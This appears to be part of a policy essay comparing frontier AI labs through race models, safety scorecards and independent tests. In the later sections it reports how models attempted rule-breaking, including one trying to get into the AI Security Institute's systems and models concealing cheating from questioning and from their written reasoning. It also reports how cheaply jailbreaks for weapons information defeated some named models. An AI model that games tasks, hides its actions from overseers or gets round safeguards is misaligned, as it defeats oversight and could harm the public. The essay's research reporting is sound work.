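In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* in 2025, Amodei described the years since he left OpenAI as almost a side-by-side experiment in two ways of building AI. As evidence, he said Anthropic had delayed the first version of Claude by roughly six months, shortly before ChatGPT appeared. He also cited Anthropic's responsible scaling policy, the first safety framework of its kind, and said the company's commitments had held up pretty well so far, "fingers crossed".

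The promises held for about another year. By April 2026 Anthropic had rewritten the policy and dropped, among other things, its promise not to go ahead if doing so would be dangerous. It argued that keeping the promise would not make the world safer while competitors went ahead. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz thinks the company was right to admit this openly but broke promises people had relied on. He says only statements of intent remain.

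Karnofsky, who pushed for the change, can answer that he never asked anyone to rely on a promise. Nine months earlier, he had warned that people who trusted a lab because of one supposedly ironclad commitment were setting themselves up for disappointment. His position is consistent, but if promises don't bind, outsiders can predict what a lab will do under new pressure only from its past behaviour, most of it from a time when far less money was involved. Karnofsky himself thought it a strong possibility that fiercer competition would leave Anthropic with nothing to spare for safety.

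Recent conduct with a great deal at stake is better evidence. Mowshowitz credits Anthropic, for example, for refusing to back down in its dispute with the US Department of War, and he puts more hope in a lab that takes a stand today than in one that says it will do so later. A record of such conduct is a fair guide to how a lab behaves now, but a much poorer guide to what it would do with a far more powerful model and a rival a month behind.

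### Respectability for the race

Some critics think a lab's carefulness does harm. People who would otherwise refuse to help build a dangerous technology may agree to do it for a company they admire, and officials may hesitate to stop work done by responsible people. According to Fortune, departing employees have asked former colleagues whether they want to keep contributing to the work. *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* (Thompson, 2026) argues that Anthropic's belief in its own commitment to safety gives it licence to favour its business aggressively. *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026), a pseudonymous essay, grants that Anthropic has probably improved some competitors' safety practices but calls its strategy deeply flawed. The essay describes that strategy as a race to build the most capable AI the company thinks it can control, followed by a pause to work on alignment.

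Karnofsky replies that the race would go on without Anthropic. He agrees that it's wrong to litter even if one person's litter makes little difference, because everyone would be better off if people who think alike held back. But he thinks AI is different because too many of the people building it don't believe in the risks or don't mind them, and they would welcome Anthropic's departure. If everyone who shared his fears left the field, he expects progress would slow only slightly.

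Later events have weakened that reply. Karnofsky said in 2025 that he would look foolish if rivals turned out to be secretly wishing they could slow down, and named Musk as someone he could not imagine wishing it. In September 2026 Musk and Altman both endorsed Amodei's call to slow down, and Fortune reports that OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki favoured voluntary steps as well as binding rules. Agreeing requires no sacrifice until somebody actually slows down, so Karnofsky may still be right about them. But his reply only concerns whether the race would continue if Anthropic left, and doesn't answer the charge that Anthropic's presence reassures the voters and officials who could stop all the labs.

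One answer to that charge is that respectability can also lend weight to a warning. Campaigners had been asking for a pause since 2023, but when Amodei, the head of a leading lab, asked for less, the leaders of rival labs answered within days. Karpf remains unimpressed, because he thinks every one of Amodei's proposals benefits Anthropic and because Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public".

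An employee can at least say how far their approval of a lab goes. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, the philosopher Carlsmith (2025) worries that joining will signal more approval than he feels, so he explains his views. He believes that Anthropic probably does more good than harm, and he feels more comfortable there than he would at some competitors. He also thinks it wrong for any private company to be able to put everyone alive in so much danger.

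### Better than the rivals, and still not fit

Carlsmith's two beliefs are compatible, and Mowshowitz combines them too when he writes that a lab can be "the best given the alternatives, and insufficient to meet the moment". Karnofsky doesn't claim that Anthropic has made AI safe either. He rated humanity's handling of the technology close to 0 out of 10, and he would probably pause development if everyone thought as he does. These writers defend distinguishing among labs because they want better decisions about where to work, whom to pressure and what to copy, which don't require any lab to pass an absolute test.

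Amodei believes that the right choices can make the risks very small and that it is possible to build AI safely, and he says Anthropic would stop if it came to think otherwise. That is close to claiming that Anthropic is fit, which a better record than OpenAI's or xAI's can't establish. When Carlsmith joined Anthropic, he wrote that he did not think it or anyone else had an adequate plan for building superintelligence.

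## The case that the least cautious lab decides the outcome for all

Even if one lab found an adequate plan for building superintelligence, someone who holds the systemic claim would still worry about pressure from less careful rivals and about catastrophes that start at those rivals. Economists study such pressure by looking for an equilibrium, a state in which no competitor can do better by changing only its own behaviour. Exposure to a rival's catastrophe would be a problem even if the labs had no influence on one another's behaviour.

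These two arguments are in tension. If competitive pressure worked perfectly, all labs would end up equally careless. Wide differences among the labs are therefore evidence against the strongest version of the equilibrium argument, but they make exposure more worrying.

### A race between teams

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended rather than causing a disaster.

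A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. How it values a rival's success depends on what the model calls enmity. With enmity of 1, losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster, and with enmity of 0 the team doesn't mind who wins. A team that cuts safety slightly is slightly more likely to win, but also slightly more likely to cause a disaster if it does. When no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, these two effects balance at

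safety = (range of capability) ÷ (enmity × number of teams),

or at complete safety if the formula gives more than 1. With a range of 1 and full enmity, two teams settle at a safety level of 1/2, which means a 50% chance of disaster. Five teams settle at 1/5, which means 80%. If enmity is halved, two teams take every precaution, while five still run a 60% risk.

The chance of disaster can rise when all teams know one another's capabilities. For two teams at full enmity, it rises from 50% to 67%, because a leader with a close rival takes fewer safety precautions to stay ahead.

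In this model, only the winner can cause a disaster. The least cautious team therefore decides the outcome only if it wins the race through carelessness or its carelessness frightens the leader into cutting corners. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) raises the first possibility, warning that developers willing to "throw safety out the window" may reach superintelligence first.

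### Why a cautious lab loosens its restrictions

Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, assumes instead that every lab will have a competing product and that any of these products could cause a catastrophe. Each lab chooses how loosely to restrict its technology, and looser restrictions make its product stronger. At some level of looseness the technology becomes catastrophic, but nobody knows where that level is. It is the same for every lab, so the chance of catastrophe depends only on the lab with the loosest restrictions.

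A catastrophe costs every lab 1, whoever causes it. Surviving but losing the competition is worth 0, and winning is worth π, which can differ from lab to lab. A lab's expected payoff is therefore

(chance of no catastrophe) × (chance of winning) × π − (chance of catastrophe).

A lab's chance of winning is its x raised to the power α, divided by the sum of x^α over all labs. The exponent α measures how decisive a stronger product is. With two labs and α = 5, a lab that is 10% looser than its rival wins about 62% of the time.

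If a lab is stricter than its loosest rival, loosening its restrictions to the rival's level makes it more likely to win. This doesn't change the risk of catastrophe, because the rival already sets that risk. The lab therefore gains by loosening, however much it fears a catastrophe. Every lab stricter than the loosest has this incentive, so in equilibrium all labs end up with the same level of restrictions.

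That level holds only if no lab wants to depart from it. No lab wants to tighten its restrictions alone, since it would lose customers and make nobody safer. A lab might want to loosen them, which would raise both its chance of winning and everyone's risk. The lab that values winning most is the most tempted to do this. If that lab would not loosen its restrictions, neither would the others, so only the highest π among the labs matters.

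For N labs, the keenest one gains nothing from loosening slightly if

(N − 1)/N² × π/(1 + π/N) × α ≤ survival elasticity.

The left side is the incentive to win, which grows with π and α. The survival elasticity is the percentage by which the chance of avoiding catastrophe falls when the labs loosen by 1%. Restraint can last only where loosening is dangerous enough to outweigh the incentive to win.

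In an invented example with two labs and α = 5, there is no danger up to x = 1, and above that the chance of survival is exp(−0.05(x − 1)), which makes the elasticity 0.05x. The keener lab has π = 0.1, so it considers a catastrophe ten times as bad as winning is good. The left side is 1/4 × 0.1/1.05 × 5, or about 0.119. The elasticity reaches that value at x ≈ 2.38, where the chance of survival is about 93.3%, so the labs run a risk of about 6.7% even in the least reckless equilibrium.

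| Keener lab's π | Other lab's π | Level both labs choose | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.02 | 1 | none |
| 0.1 | 0.02 | 2.38 | 6.7% |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 2.38 | 6.7% |
| 0.2 | 0.02 | 4.55 | about 16% |

Two very cautious labs would stop at the safe limit. If a lab more eager to compete replaces one of them, the remaining cautious lab follows it to 2.38, whatever its own views. Neither lab would gain from a larger jump in these cases either, but this needs a separate check because the condition covers only small steps. Looser outcomes are also possible, and having no restrictions is always an equilibrium, because a lab that tightened its restrictions alone would only lose ground.

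Real companies' safety records differ, so Polborn's prediction that all labs choose the same level looks wrong as a description of them. But much of a safety record has little to do with how strong a product is. A lab can publish a thorough system card or protect whistleblowers without weakening its model. Competition should equalize the precautions that weaken or delay a product. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which drew on a survey of 272 experts, gives two examples: restricting dangerous capabilities and securing model weights. Both make the developer less competitive, while most of the benefit goes to society. Precautions like these are the best test of the equilibrium argument.

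Polborn also considers a version in which pushing the technology further costs money. A lab that cares much less about winning may then stay stricter than its rivals, which fits the real industry better, but the rivals still set the level of danger.

### Whether one lab's caution slows the rest

A year later, Polborn and two colleagues took a more hopeful view of promises. Their paper, *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. UChicago Harris (2026), the school where two of them work, explains that if one company can convincingly commit to moving more cautiously, its competitors should slow down as well.

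Much of the disagreement comes from whether a lab can commit itself in advance. In Polborn's earlier model the labs choose at the same time, so none can influence another by going first. His payoff formula gives a different answer if the cautious lab can commit to x = 1 and the rival, with π = 0.1, sees this before choosing. The rival can then win most of the time by being only a little looser, and its best choice is about x = 1.36. The risk of catastrophe falls from 6.7% to 1.8%. The cautious lab's chance of winning falls from 50% to about 18%, but a lab that considers a catastrophe fifty times as bad as winning is good is still better off. Polborn suggests in a footnote that labs moving in turn would still end up at the least reckless common level, but with these numbers the lab that moves first does better by staying below it.

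All this depends on the rival believing the commitment. Anthropic dropped its promise not to go ahead when that would be dangerous, which gives competitors a reason to doubt the next such promise.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates how much rivals might respond. In Gan's model, three labs choose what share of their computing power to devote to making AI more capable. At 50% each, they take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe during that time. Gan takes those starting figures from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so they illustrate the mechanism and don't measure the danger. If a rule held every lab to the pace best for all three together, the transition would take 69 months and the risk would fall to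 6%.

If only one lab adopts the slower pace, its rivals cut their research share from 50% to 35% and the risk falls to 57%, which is 27% of the improvement a common rule would bring. One lab's restraint helps considerably in this scenario, but most of the danger remains. But when one lab slows only slightly, its rivals slow down only if the prize for winning is large compared with what every surviving lab keeps anyway. If the prize is comparatively small, they speed up.

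Gan also shows why spending more on safety may reduce risk less than expected. If all three labs raise safety research from 5% to 25% of their computing power, they also use some of the added safety to go faster, raising capability research from 50% to 75%. The risk still falls from 75% to about 54%, but it would fall further if they didn't speed up.

### More rivals, or fewer

Race models differ on whether adding competitors increases the risk. Polborn (2025) finds that the risk is highest with two rivals, provided that no lab values winning more than it fears a catastrophe. In the invented example with π = 0.1, going from two labs to five lowers the risk in the least reckless equilibrium from 6.7% to about 4%. The risk falls because, with more rivals, slightly relaxing its precautions is less likely to win a lab the race, while a catastrophe would harm it just as much.

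Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion because they treat safety as something that uses a firm's resources. When more firms share a fixed pool of resources, a larger share goes to speed and less to safety. In Gan's main scenario, two labs run a 53% risk, three run 75%, and four or five run 81%. With each additional lab, every lab bears a smaller share of the danger it creates and has another rival to take the prize from.

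Polborn's result also relies on all labs facing the same hidden limit. If five labs stop at the same level, either all are safe or none is, so the fifth adds no new way to fail. This assumption may be roughly right for a flaw in a shared training method, but it is clearly wrong for theft, because each company has its own computers and employees, and a new company gives thieves another target. For risks of that kind, it seems safer to assume that more labs mean more danger.

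### When labs wait for one another

Competition can also make firms too slow. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) studies two firms that can either release a product now or test it first. The firm that releases first keeps a larger share of the market later if its product turns out to be safe.

Suppose there is a 30% chance that both products share a dangerous flaw, which testing would certainly reveal. Serving the whole market with a safe product earns 1 in the first period and 2 in the second. Serving it with an unsafe product costs 3, and the maker then withdraws the product. If both firms test first, each can expect to earn 0.7. A firm that releases alone can expect to lose 0.2 in the first period, but if it keeps 80% of the later market, it can expect to gain 1.12 in the second, for a total of 0.92. Both firms therefore release immediately, split the market and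 can expect 0.6 each. Both would have preferred to wait, but neither could trust the other to do so.

Poor tests can reverse this. If only a real release will reveal the flaw, each firm would prefer that the other release first. Both may then hold back even when releasing would be in their joint interest.

This second result holds only if firms can withdraw an unsafe product before it does further harm. That condition is reasonable for a chatbot that gives bad financial advice, but not for an engineered pathogen or an AI system that has escaped control. Labs can still learn from a rival's smaller accidents, as Amodei hoped they would from the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident. The free-riding that makes firms wait therefore protects only weakly against the catastrophes at issue here, while the advantage of going first remains.

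### Whether a greater danger holds labs back

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) find that labs can become more careful as the danger grows, even without government intervention. In their model, two firms profit from being ahead, while the level of capability that society can handle safely rises at a steady rate. Once the leading firm exceeds that level, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits for good. They race if the danger is low and pace themselves if it is high enough, with the leader pausing until the safe level or its rival catches up. In between, they may do either, depending on what each expects of the other.

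*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the opposite result. A catastrophe hurts every competitor, whoever causes it. The harm therefore cancels out when a competitor compares deploying now with letting a rival deploy, so the prospect of even an enormous catastrophe deters nobody.

The two results differ over whether holding back makes a lab any safer. If a rival is certain to go ahead anyway, a lab that holds back gives up the prize without reducing the danger. If a pause by the leader would delay the most dangerous systems, greater danger gives it more reason to pause. Both situations occur in Polborn's model, where a strict lab with a looser rival can't reduce the risk, but the loosest lab can avoid increasing it.

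A lab may even take part in a race it expects to end badly. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that with enough competitors, firms keep racing even when the expected value of reaching the goal is negative. A rival's catastrophe would harm them whether or not they took part, so they may as well try to win. UChicago Harris offers this as a reason why some AI leaders warn about the technology and call for regulation while investing billions of dollars in it. If this is right, their warnings can be sincere without changing their behaviour, so sincerity is a poor measure of whether a lab is fit.

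### One failure is enough

The exposure argument depends only on the fact that a catastrophe at one lab can harm everyone, not on any theory of how labs respond to one another. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) applies this point to the industry's own interests, noting that a single developer's carelessness "could devastate the entire industry" and that having more developers makes a catastrophic error more likely.

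Suppose, again with invented numbers, that four labs each have a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe over five years and a fifth lab has a 20% chance. If their failures are independent, the chance that none of them causes a catastrophe is 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.80, or about 74%.

| Invented example | Chance of catastrophe if failures are independent | If failures overlap as much as possible |
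|---|---|---|
| Four labs at 2%, one at 20% | 26% | 20% |
| Fifth lab improves to 2% | 10% | 2% |
| Other four labs improve to zero | 20% | 20% |

Even if the four careful labs became perfect, the world would still face a 20% risk from the careless one. Bringing the careless lab up to the others' current standard does much more good. It does the most good if the labs' failures overlap, because the careful labs then add no risk beyond what the careless one already creates.

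The example gives two reasons not to put all the blame on the fifth lab. Closing it would still leave a risk of about 8% from the other four, and eleven independent labs at 2% each would together be about as dangerous as one lab at 20%.

The exposure argument also relies on individual records, because they show which lab is the most dangerous. A defender of the industry can fairly answer that the remedy is to deal with that lab, not to condemn the other four. But the careful labs have no authority over the careless one, so someone else would have to hold it to a minimum standard.

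### Which dangers depend on the weakest lab

Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* uses a city wall to explain three ways people's efforts can combine. The analysis comes from the economist Jack Hirshleifer's 1983 work on public goods. If the wall's strength depends on everyone's combined work, the city's safety depends on total effort. If attackers can climb over the lowest point, safety depends on the weakest link. If the city has several walls and only the highest matters, safety depends on the best single effort, or "best shot".

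Theft comes closest to a weakest-link risk, where the least careful actor determines the size of the risk. A thief who would accept any of several models can attack the company with the poorest security, and better protection elsewhere won't stop that. A thief who wants one particular model has less choice, so the security of the lab that owns it matters more.

Misuse works similarly when someone can choose among models. One lab's safeguards will stop people who try only that lab, but a determined person seeking help with a biological weapon can try one model after another until they find one with the necessary knowledge and poor safeguards. If the worst lab improves, that person can move on to the next worst, so the benefit depends on how much better the second lab's safeguards are than the first's were.

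The total risk of loss of control is closer to a sum across labs. Nobody chooses which lab an AI system will escape from, and every lab running powerful systems adds its own risk, as in the example with five labs. A careful lab's efforts therefore reduce the total, even if a careless rival contributes most of it.

The case for having at least one excellent lab is strongest in the search for solutions, because everyone can benefit from the best lab's discoveries. This is true if one lab discovers and publishes a reliable way to control advanced AI, and also if it develops a vaccine or a method of detecting an engineered pathogen. But a way to control AI protects the world only if other labs adopt it, including the least careful one. A vaccine doesn't have that limitation, because people can take it whatever the labs do.

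Hirshleifer was fairly optimistic about weakest-link problems. When each person maintains part of a wall, few shirk, because each knows that the whole wall fails if their own part does. Harrison and Hirshleifer, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*, confirmed in experiments that people leave the work to others least in this case and most when only the best effort counts. Polborn explains that labs may behave worse because a lab that loosens its restrictions may win customers from its competitors, whereas someone who keeps their part of a wall lower than their neighbour's only saves effort.

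Varian adds that when people differ in how burdensome they find it to take care, a weakest-link system becomes less reliable as more of them join, because each newcomer may be less careful than anyone already in it. In such a system, making whoever causes a failure pay for the damage is generally not enough, and courts have to set a level of care that everyone must meet. For frontier labs, that would mean a common minimum standard, whatever the best of them does voluntarily.

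### If the careless labs are behind

In the examples so far, the careless lab's models are as capable as anyone else's. If its models lag behind, the lab may be less of a threat, and a defender of the careful leading labs could argue that only the leaders' conduct matters.

The objection has some force against the equilibrium argument, because in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, even a reckless rival puts little pressure on a leader that is far ahead. When capabilities are public, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by the level of enmity. At full enmity, a leader that is 0.1 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.1 and runs a 90% risk of disaster. The risk falls to 50% with a lead of 0.5 and to zero with a lead of 1.

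A rival may take more risks if it falls behind. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of people choose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. A safe choice moved a player forward 1 step and an unsafe one 1.5, but unsafe choices raised the player's own chance of a setback. The 338 participants analysed chose the unsafe option more often when they were behind and after their opponent had chosen it. Winners also tended to have played less safely than losers, which fits the worry that a race selects for carelessness.

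The experiment is modest evidence about how companies behave. The findings on race position came from exploratory analysis after the planned hypotheses had failed, and the setbacks hurt only the player who took the risk. Managers of a billion-dollar company also answer to advisers, investors and lawyers. Still, the experiment gives some reason to doubt that a lagging lab will accept its place.

Secrecy also affects how cautious labs are, since leading labs have stronger models internally than the ones they sell. Armstrong and colleagues find that labs are safest when they know nothing about anyone's capabilities, because nobody can see a rival close behind. Fudenberg and Koh find that hidden capabilities make it harder for firms to pace themselves, because a firm can build up a lead before its competitor notices. Ignorance may therefore make labs more careful when they choose their precautions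 once and for all, but it undermines an arrangement in which each lab slows down only as long as the others do.

A lag helps much less against the exposure argument. The fifth lab has a 20% risk, spread evenly over five years. If it reaches the dangerous level of capability six months after the others, it still has four and a half years to cause a catastrophe, and its risk falls only to about 18%. A one-year lag lowers it to about 16%. The lab would have to be about four and a half years behind to match the careful labs' 2%. In late 2026, a company that far behind would have models less capable than the original ChatGPT, released in November 2022, and would not be considered a frontier lab.

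The calculation leaves out what everyone else does during the delay. In Fudenberg and Koh's set-up, if the level of capability that society can handle rises half as fast as the labs advance, a lab six months behind the leader enters the danger zone a year after the leader does. Software companies could spend that year using the leader's model to find and fix weaknesses in their software before a careless lab releases an equally capable model. Developing and distributing a vaccine might take longer, and better knowledge of how to control AI systems helps only if the lagging lab applies it.

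The lag would also matter more if AI began to speed up its own development. In Gan's scenario most of the progress comes in the final months, so when the leader reaches the end of the 18-month period, a lab six months behind on the same path has made less than a third of the leader's progress. A leader with AI far beyond its rivals' might be able to protect everyone from what they build later. But the leader might also have become the main danger, in which case the careless labs' lag would not be reassuring. Theft of the leader's model would also eliminate the lag.

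## How far apart the labs are on scorecards and independent tests

The example with a careless fifth lab assumed a tenfold difference in risk between that lab and the others. Nobody can measure how likely a real lab is to cause a catastrophe, but researchers have graded what the labs publish and tested how their models behave. The gaps between labs range from more than a hundredfold to almost nothing, depending on what the researchers measured.

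### Grades from an expert panel

For the Summer 2026 edition of its AI Safety Index, the Future of Life Institute gave seven reviewers evidence on 37 indicators, such as whether a company pays outsiders who find flaws in its models and whether it publishes its whistleblowing policy. Reviewers gave letter grades in the domains they knew best and decided for themselves how much each indicator should count. The institute converted the grades into numbers, from 0 for an F to 4.3 for an A+, and averaged them.

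| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Current harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 (C+) | C+ | B- | D+ | B- |
| OpenAI | 2.28 (C) | C+ | C+ | D+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 (C) | C+ | C | D | C |
| Meta | 1.32 (D+) | D+ | C- | F | D- |
| Z.ai | 0.88 (D-) | F | D- | F | C- |
| Alibaba | 0.87 (D-) | F | D- | F | C- |
| xAI | 0.65 (F) | D- | D | F | F |
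| DeepSeek | 0.47 (F) | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | 0.33 (F) | F | F | F | F |

The remaining two domains are governance and information sharing. Three labs stand well above the bottom five, with Meta in between.

Small differences in the overall score mean little. The institute keeps each reviewer's grades confidential, so outsiders can't see how much the reviewers disagreed. If one of four reviewers in a domain raised a company's grade by a full letter, the company's overall score would rise by about 0.04, four times the gap between Z.ai and Alibaba. It would take about nine such changes to close the gap between Anthropic and OpenAI, and about seventeen to close the one between Google DeepMind and Meta.

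The order also depends on which domains go into the average. Reviewers graded xAI higher than Z.ai and Alibaba on risk assessment and safety frameworks, partly because the two Chinese companies publish no framework, but xAI ranks below both overall. It lost ground on current harms, where reviewers cited reports that people had used Grok to make sexual images of minors. This failure is grave, but it is weak evidence about how xAI would handle a model that could help someone make a biological weapon. A reader concerned only with civilisation-scale risk could reasonably put xAI ahead of both companies.

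The panel worked mainly from public documents, plus a survey that five companies answered. Those five ranked highest, perhaps partly because their answers gave reviewers more to credit. The panel considered evidence only up to 3 June 2026, so OpenAI's grades don't reflect its agents' attack on Hugging Face, which became known in July.

The institute is a nonprofit that also campaigns on the risks it grades. One of its indicators is whether a company has endorsed an October 2025 statement that called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it is safe. The panel includes Russell and Sneha Revanur, the founder of Encode. Encode's Nathan Calvin later made the nine complaints against Anthropic. A panel like this may well grade everyone harshly, which is a reason not to treat a C+ as proof of unfitness. The panel's views explain its ranking of the companies less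 well, since it put Anthropic first.

The high-ranked labs also share some omissions. No company had run human uplift trials on the flagship models the reviewers assessed, the reviewers found. These trials are controlled experiments that measure how much a model improves people's ability to cause harm. Almost no company had obtained a truly independent review of its safety tests. OpenAI disclosed that its own staff had been using the model widely for some time before outsiders finished testing it.

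### Frameworks held to the standards of older industries

SaferAI, a nonprofit that specialises in risk management, scored 12 companies' safety frameworks in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025). It used 65 weighted criteria adapted from practice in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. Anthropic came first with 34% and the Canadian developer Cohere last with 8%, while the median was 18%.

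The researchers then calculated what a company would score if it matched the industry's best score on every criterion. It would get 54%, three times the median but still far short of full marks. For someone who accepts these criteria as the standard, this strongly supports the claim that all the labs are unfit.

| Part of the framework | Best practice combined | Median company |
|---|---|---|
| Governance of risk | 75% | 20% |
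| Treatment of risk | 54% | 21% |
| Identification of risk | 47% | 16% |
| Analysis and evaluation of risk | 39% | 17% |

Companies have the most room for quick improvement in governance, because other industries worked out long ago how to appoint a risk officer or run an internal audit. Yet only Anthropic described a dedicated executive risk officer in any detail, and seven companies scored zero on internal audit. Risk analysis is harder to improve because some of the methods don't exist yet. But companies could still state how much risk they are prepared to accept, and all of them scored below 25% on that.

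Stelling and colleagues concede that low scores may be natural in such a young field. They scored whether a framework contains a commitment, not how good the commitment is or whether the company keeps it. Companies including Anthropic have since revised their frameworks.

Anthropic's first place in SaferAI's ranking adds only a little to its first place in the Index, because the two rankings partly reflect the same strengths in the same documents. For the Index's safety frameworks domain, the Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's indicators and drew on SaferAI's evidence, although the Institute's own reviewers decided the grades.

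### Promises to the White House

Wang and colleagues checked 16 companies against their pledges to the US government. OpenAI scored highest, satisfying 25 of the 30 indicators, or 83.3%. Anthropic scored 80%, Google 76.7%, Microsoft 73.3%, and Amazon and Meta 66.7% each. Apple came last with 13.3%.

The scores span 70 percentage points, but most of that range separates the large model developers from companies such as Apple, Palantir and Adobe. The four frontier labs in the study are only 17 points apart. The companies that scored worst in the Index, including xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, had not signed the pledges, so they have no score in the study.

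OpenAI beat Anthropic by one yes-or-no indicator. The two people who scored each company disagreed on about a quarter of their decisions, or roughly seven indicators per company, before the whole team settled the differences. Some points were also easy to earn. Companies that made no images or audio still got credit for watermarking them, and Meta earned its child-protection point by partnering with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child exploitation. The evidence ends in December 2024, so it predates every model in current use.

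Anthropic's score depends heavily on the standard used. It scored 80% against what companies had promised the White House and 34% against practices from older industries. A defender and a critic of the labs could each quote an accurate figure and reach opposite verdicts on the company.

### What it costs to defeat a model's safeguards

All three scorecards rely heavily on what companies write about themselves. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, tested four models directly for *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). It ran the same attacks on each model under the same conditions, using several hundred thousand prompts in all. It looked for universal jailbreaks, which it defined as reusable attacks that succeed on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in an area such as chemistry or computer security. It then estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to find one.

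In FAR.AI's tests, $58 was enough to obtain harmful information from xAI's Grok 4.5 in every area tested, and $24 was enough for computer security alone. The safeguards on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro failed for under $300. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one with its methods would cost more than $14,000, at least 240 times the cost for Grok.

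Google's result is the most surprising. Google ranks just behind OpenAI in the Index, with the same C+ for risk assessment, but its model's safeguards cost less than 1/45 as much to defeat as OpenAI's, which puts it much closer to xAI. Google's good documents were a poor guide to how well this model would withstand an attack.

FAR.AI says other developers already use defences against every weakness it found. If so, Google and xAI could have protected these models better with existing methods. The test results are among the best evidence for judging labs individually, because they concern a catastrophic risk, the testers treated every model alike, and two companies did much better.

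The dollar amounts assume a low-effort attacker using FAR.AI's own tools, and for some models an expert found about ten times as many universal jailbreaks. The $14,000 is an estimated minimum for an attack that FAR.AI never found, and a well-funded group could spend many times that much. But getting forbidden answers from a model is only one step towards building a weapon. FAR.AI calls itself independent, though its announcement doesn't name its funders.

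The results also quantify the earlier point about attackers who can choose among models. If xAI alone improved, an attacker restricted to these four models could switch to Gemini for under $300. If Google improved as well, the price would rise above $14,000. FAR.AI tested no open-weight models in this comparison, and those may cost attackers even less.

In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched a later test, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which covers many more models and measures how often a single jailbreak attempt succeeds. Attempts to get help with chemical weapons succeeded 1.4% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Neon. For biological weapons, the rates were 2.9% and 6.2%.

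A fourfold difference is less reassuring when someone can keep trying. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, the chemical figures would be as follows.

| Attempts | Chance of at least one success, GPT-6.2 Astra | Chance of at least one success, Gemini 4 Neon |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4% | 5.7% |
| 10 | about 13% | about 44% |
| 50 | about 51% | about 95% |

Real attempts are not independent, and a lab that monitors for suspicious accounts may stop someone long before the fiftieth attempt. Without such monitoring, even the better model would offer limited protection against a patient attacker.

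Gray Swan has commercial ties to the companies it tests. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Gray Swan pays for its public evaluations itself under a written conflict-of-interest policy. But it also sells private evaluations to AI developers, and its sales page, *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship*, offers labs findings they can cite when they release a model. Its co-founder Zico Kolter sits on OpenAI's board, according to PulseAugur's *Gray Swan tackles AI security risks with advanced red teaming tools*, and OpenAI does very well in Gray Swan's tests. None of this shows that the results are biased. Gray Swan publishes its data for each model but keeps the test questions private so that developers can't train on them. As a result, outsiders can't repeat the tests exactly.

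### How often models cheat

Safeguards concern what a model does for a malicious user. Loss of control depends more on what a model does when nobody has asked it to misbehave. Researchers study a mild form of such unprompted misbehavior called reward hacking, or cheating, in which a model reaches its goal by a shortcut the task did not permit.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave five OpenAI and Anthropic models hacking exercises in a simulated environment, with rules about what they could attack. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as breaking those rules to reach the goal. All five models cheated without being prompted to. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates.

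| Model | Developer | Runs with attempted cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | 7.8% |

Each model's rate comes from 475 runs, so chance alone could move it by two or three percentage points in either direction. The differences between neighbouring models in the table may therefore not be real. The difference between the companies seems more likely to be real, since OpenAI's three models averaged 12.7% and Anthropic's two about 8.5%. It is still small compared with the gap in safeguards between Grok and the leading models.

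In one misconfigured, unsolvable exercise, a model wrote and ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's own systems. AISI says the attempt did no damage but could have worked against less secure systems. Asking models about their conduct did not reliably detect cheating, because they didn't consistently acknowledge it and described it as wrong less than half the time. Checking their written reasoning was not reliable either, since it contained no sign of the unauthorised action in 40% of GPT-5.6 Sol's cases.

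AISI used another AI model to search the records for cheating and treats its figures as minimums, because the model may have missed some cases. AISI is a research body inside the UK government and doesn't have Gray Swan's commercial ties, but it depends on companies for access. It could not see the full reasoning of GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.5.

AISI found no consistent relationship between how capable a model was and how often it cheated. It concluded that how a developer trains a model substantially affects cheating. If that is right, labs are responsible for much of their models' conduct, which weakens the argument that all labs are unfit because they share the same methods, at least for today's systems.

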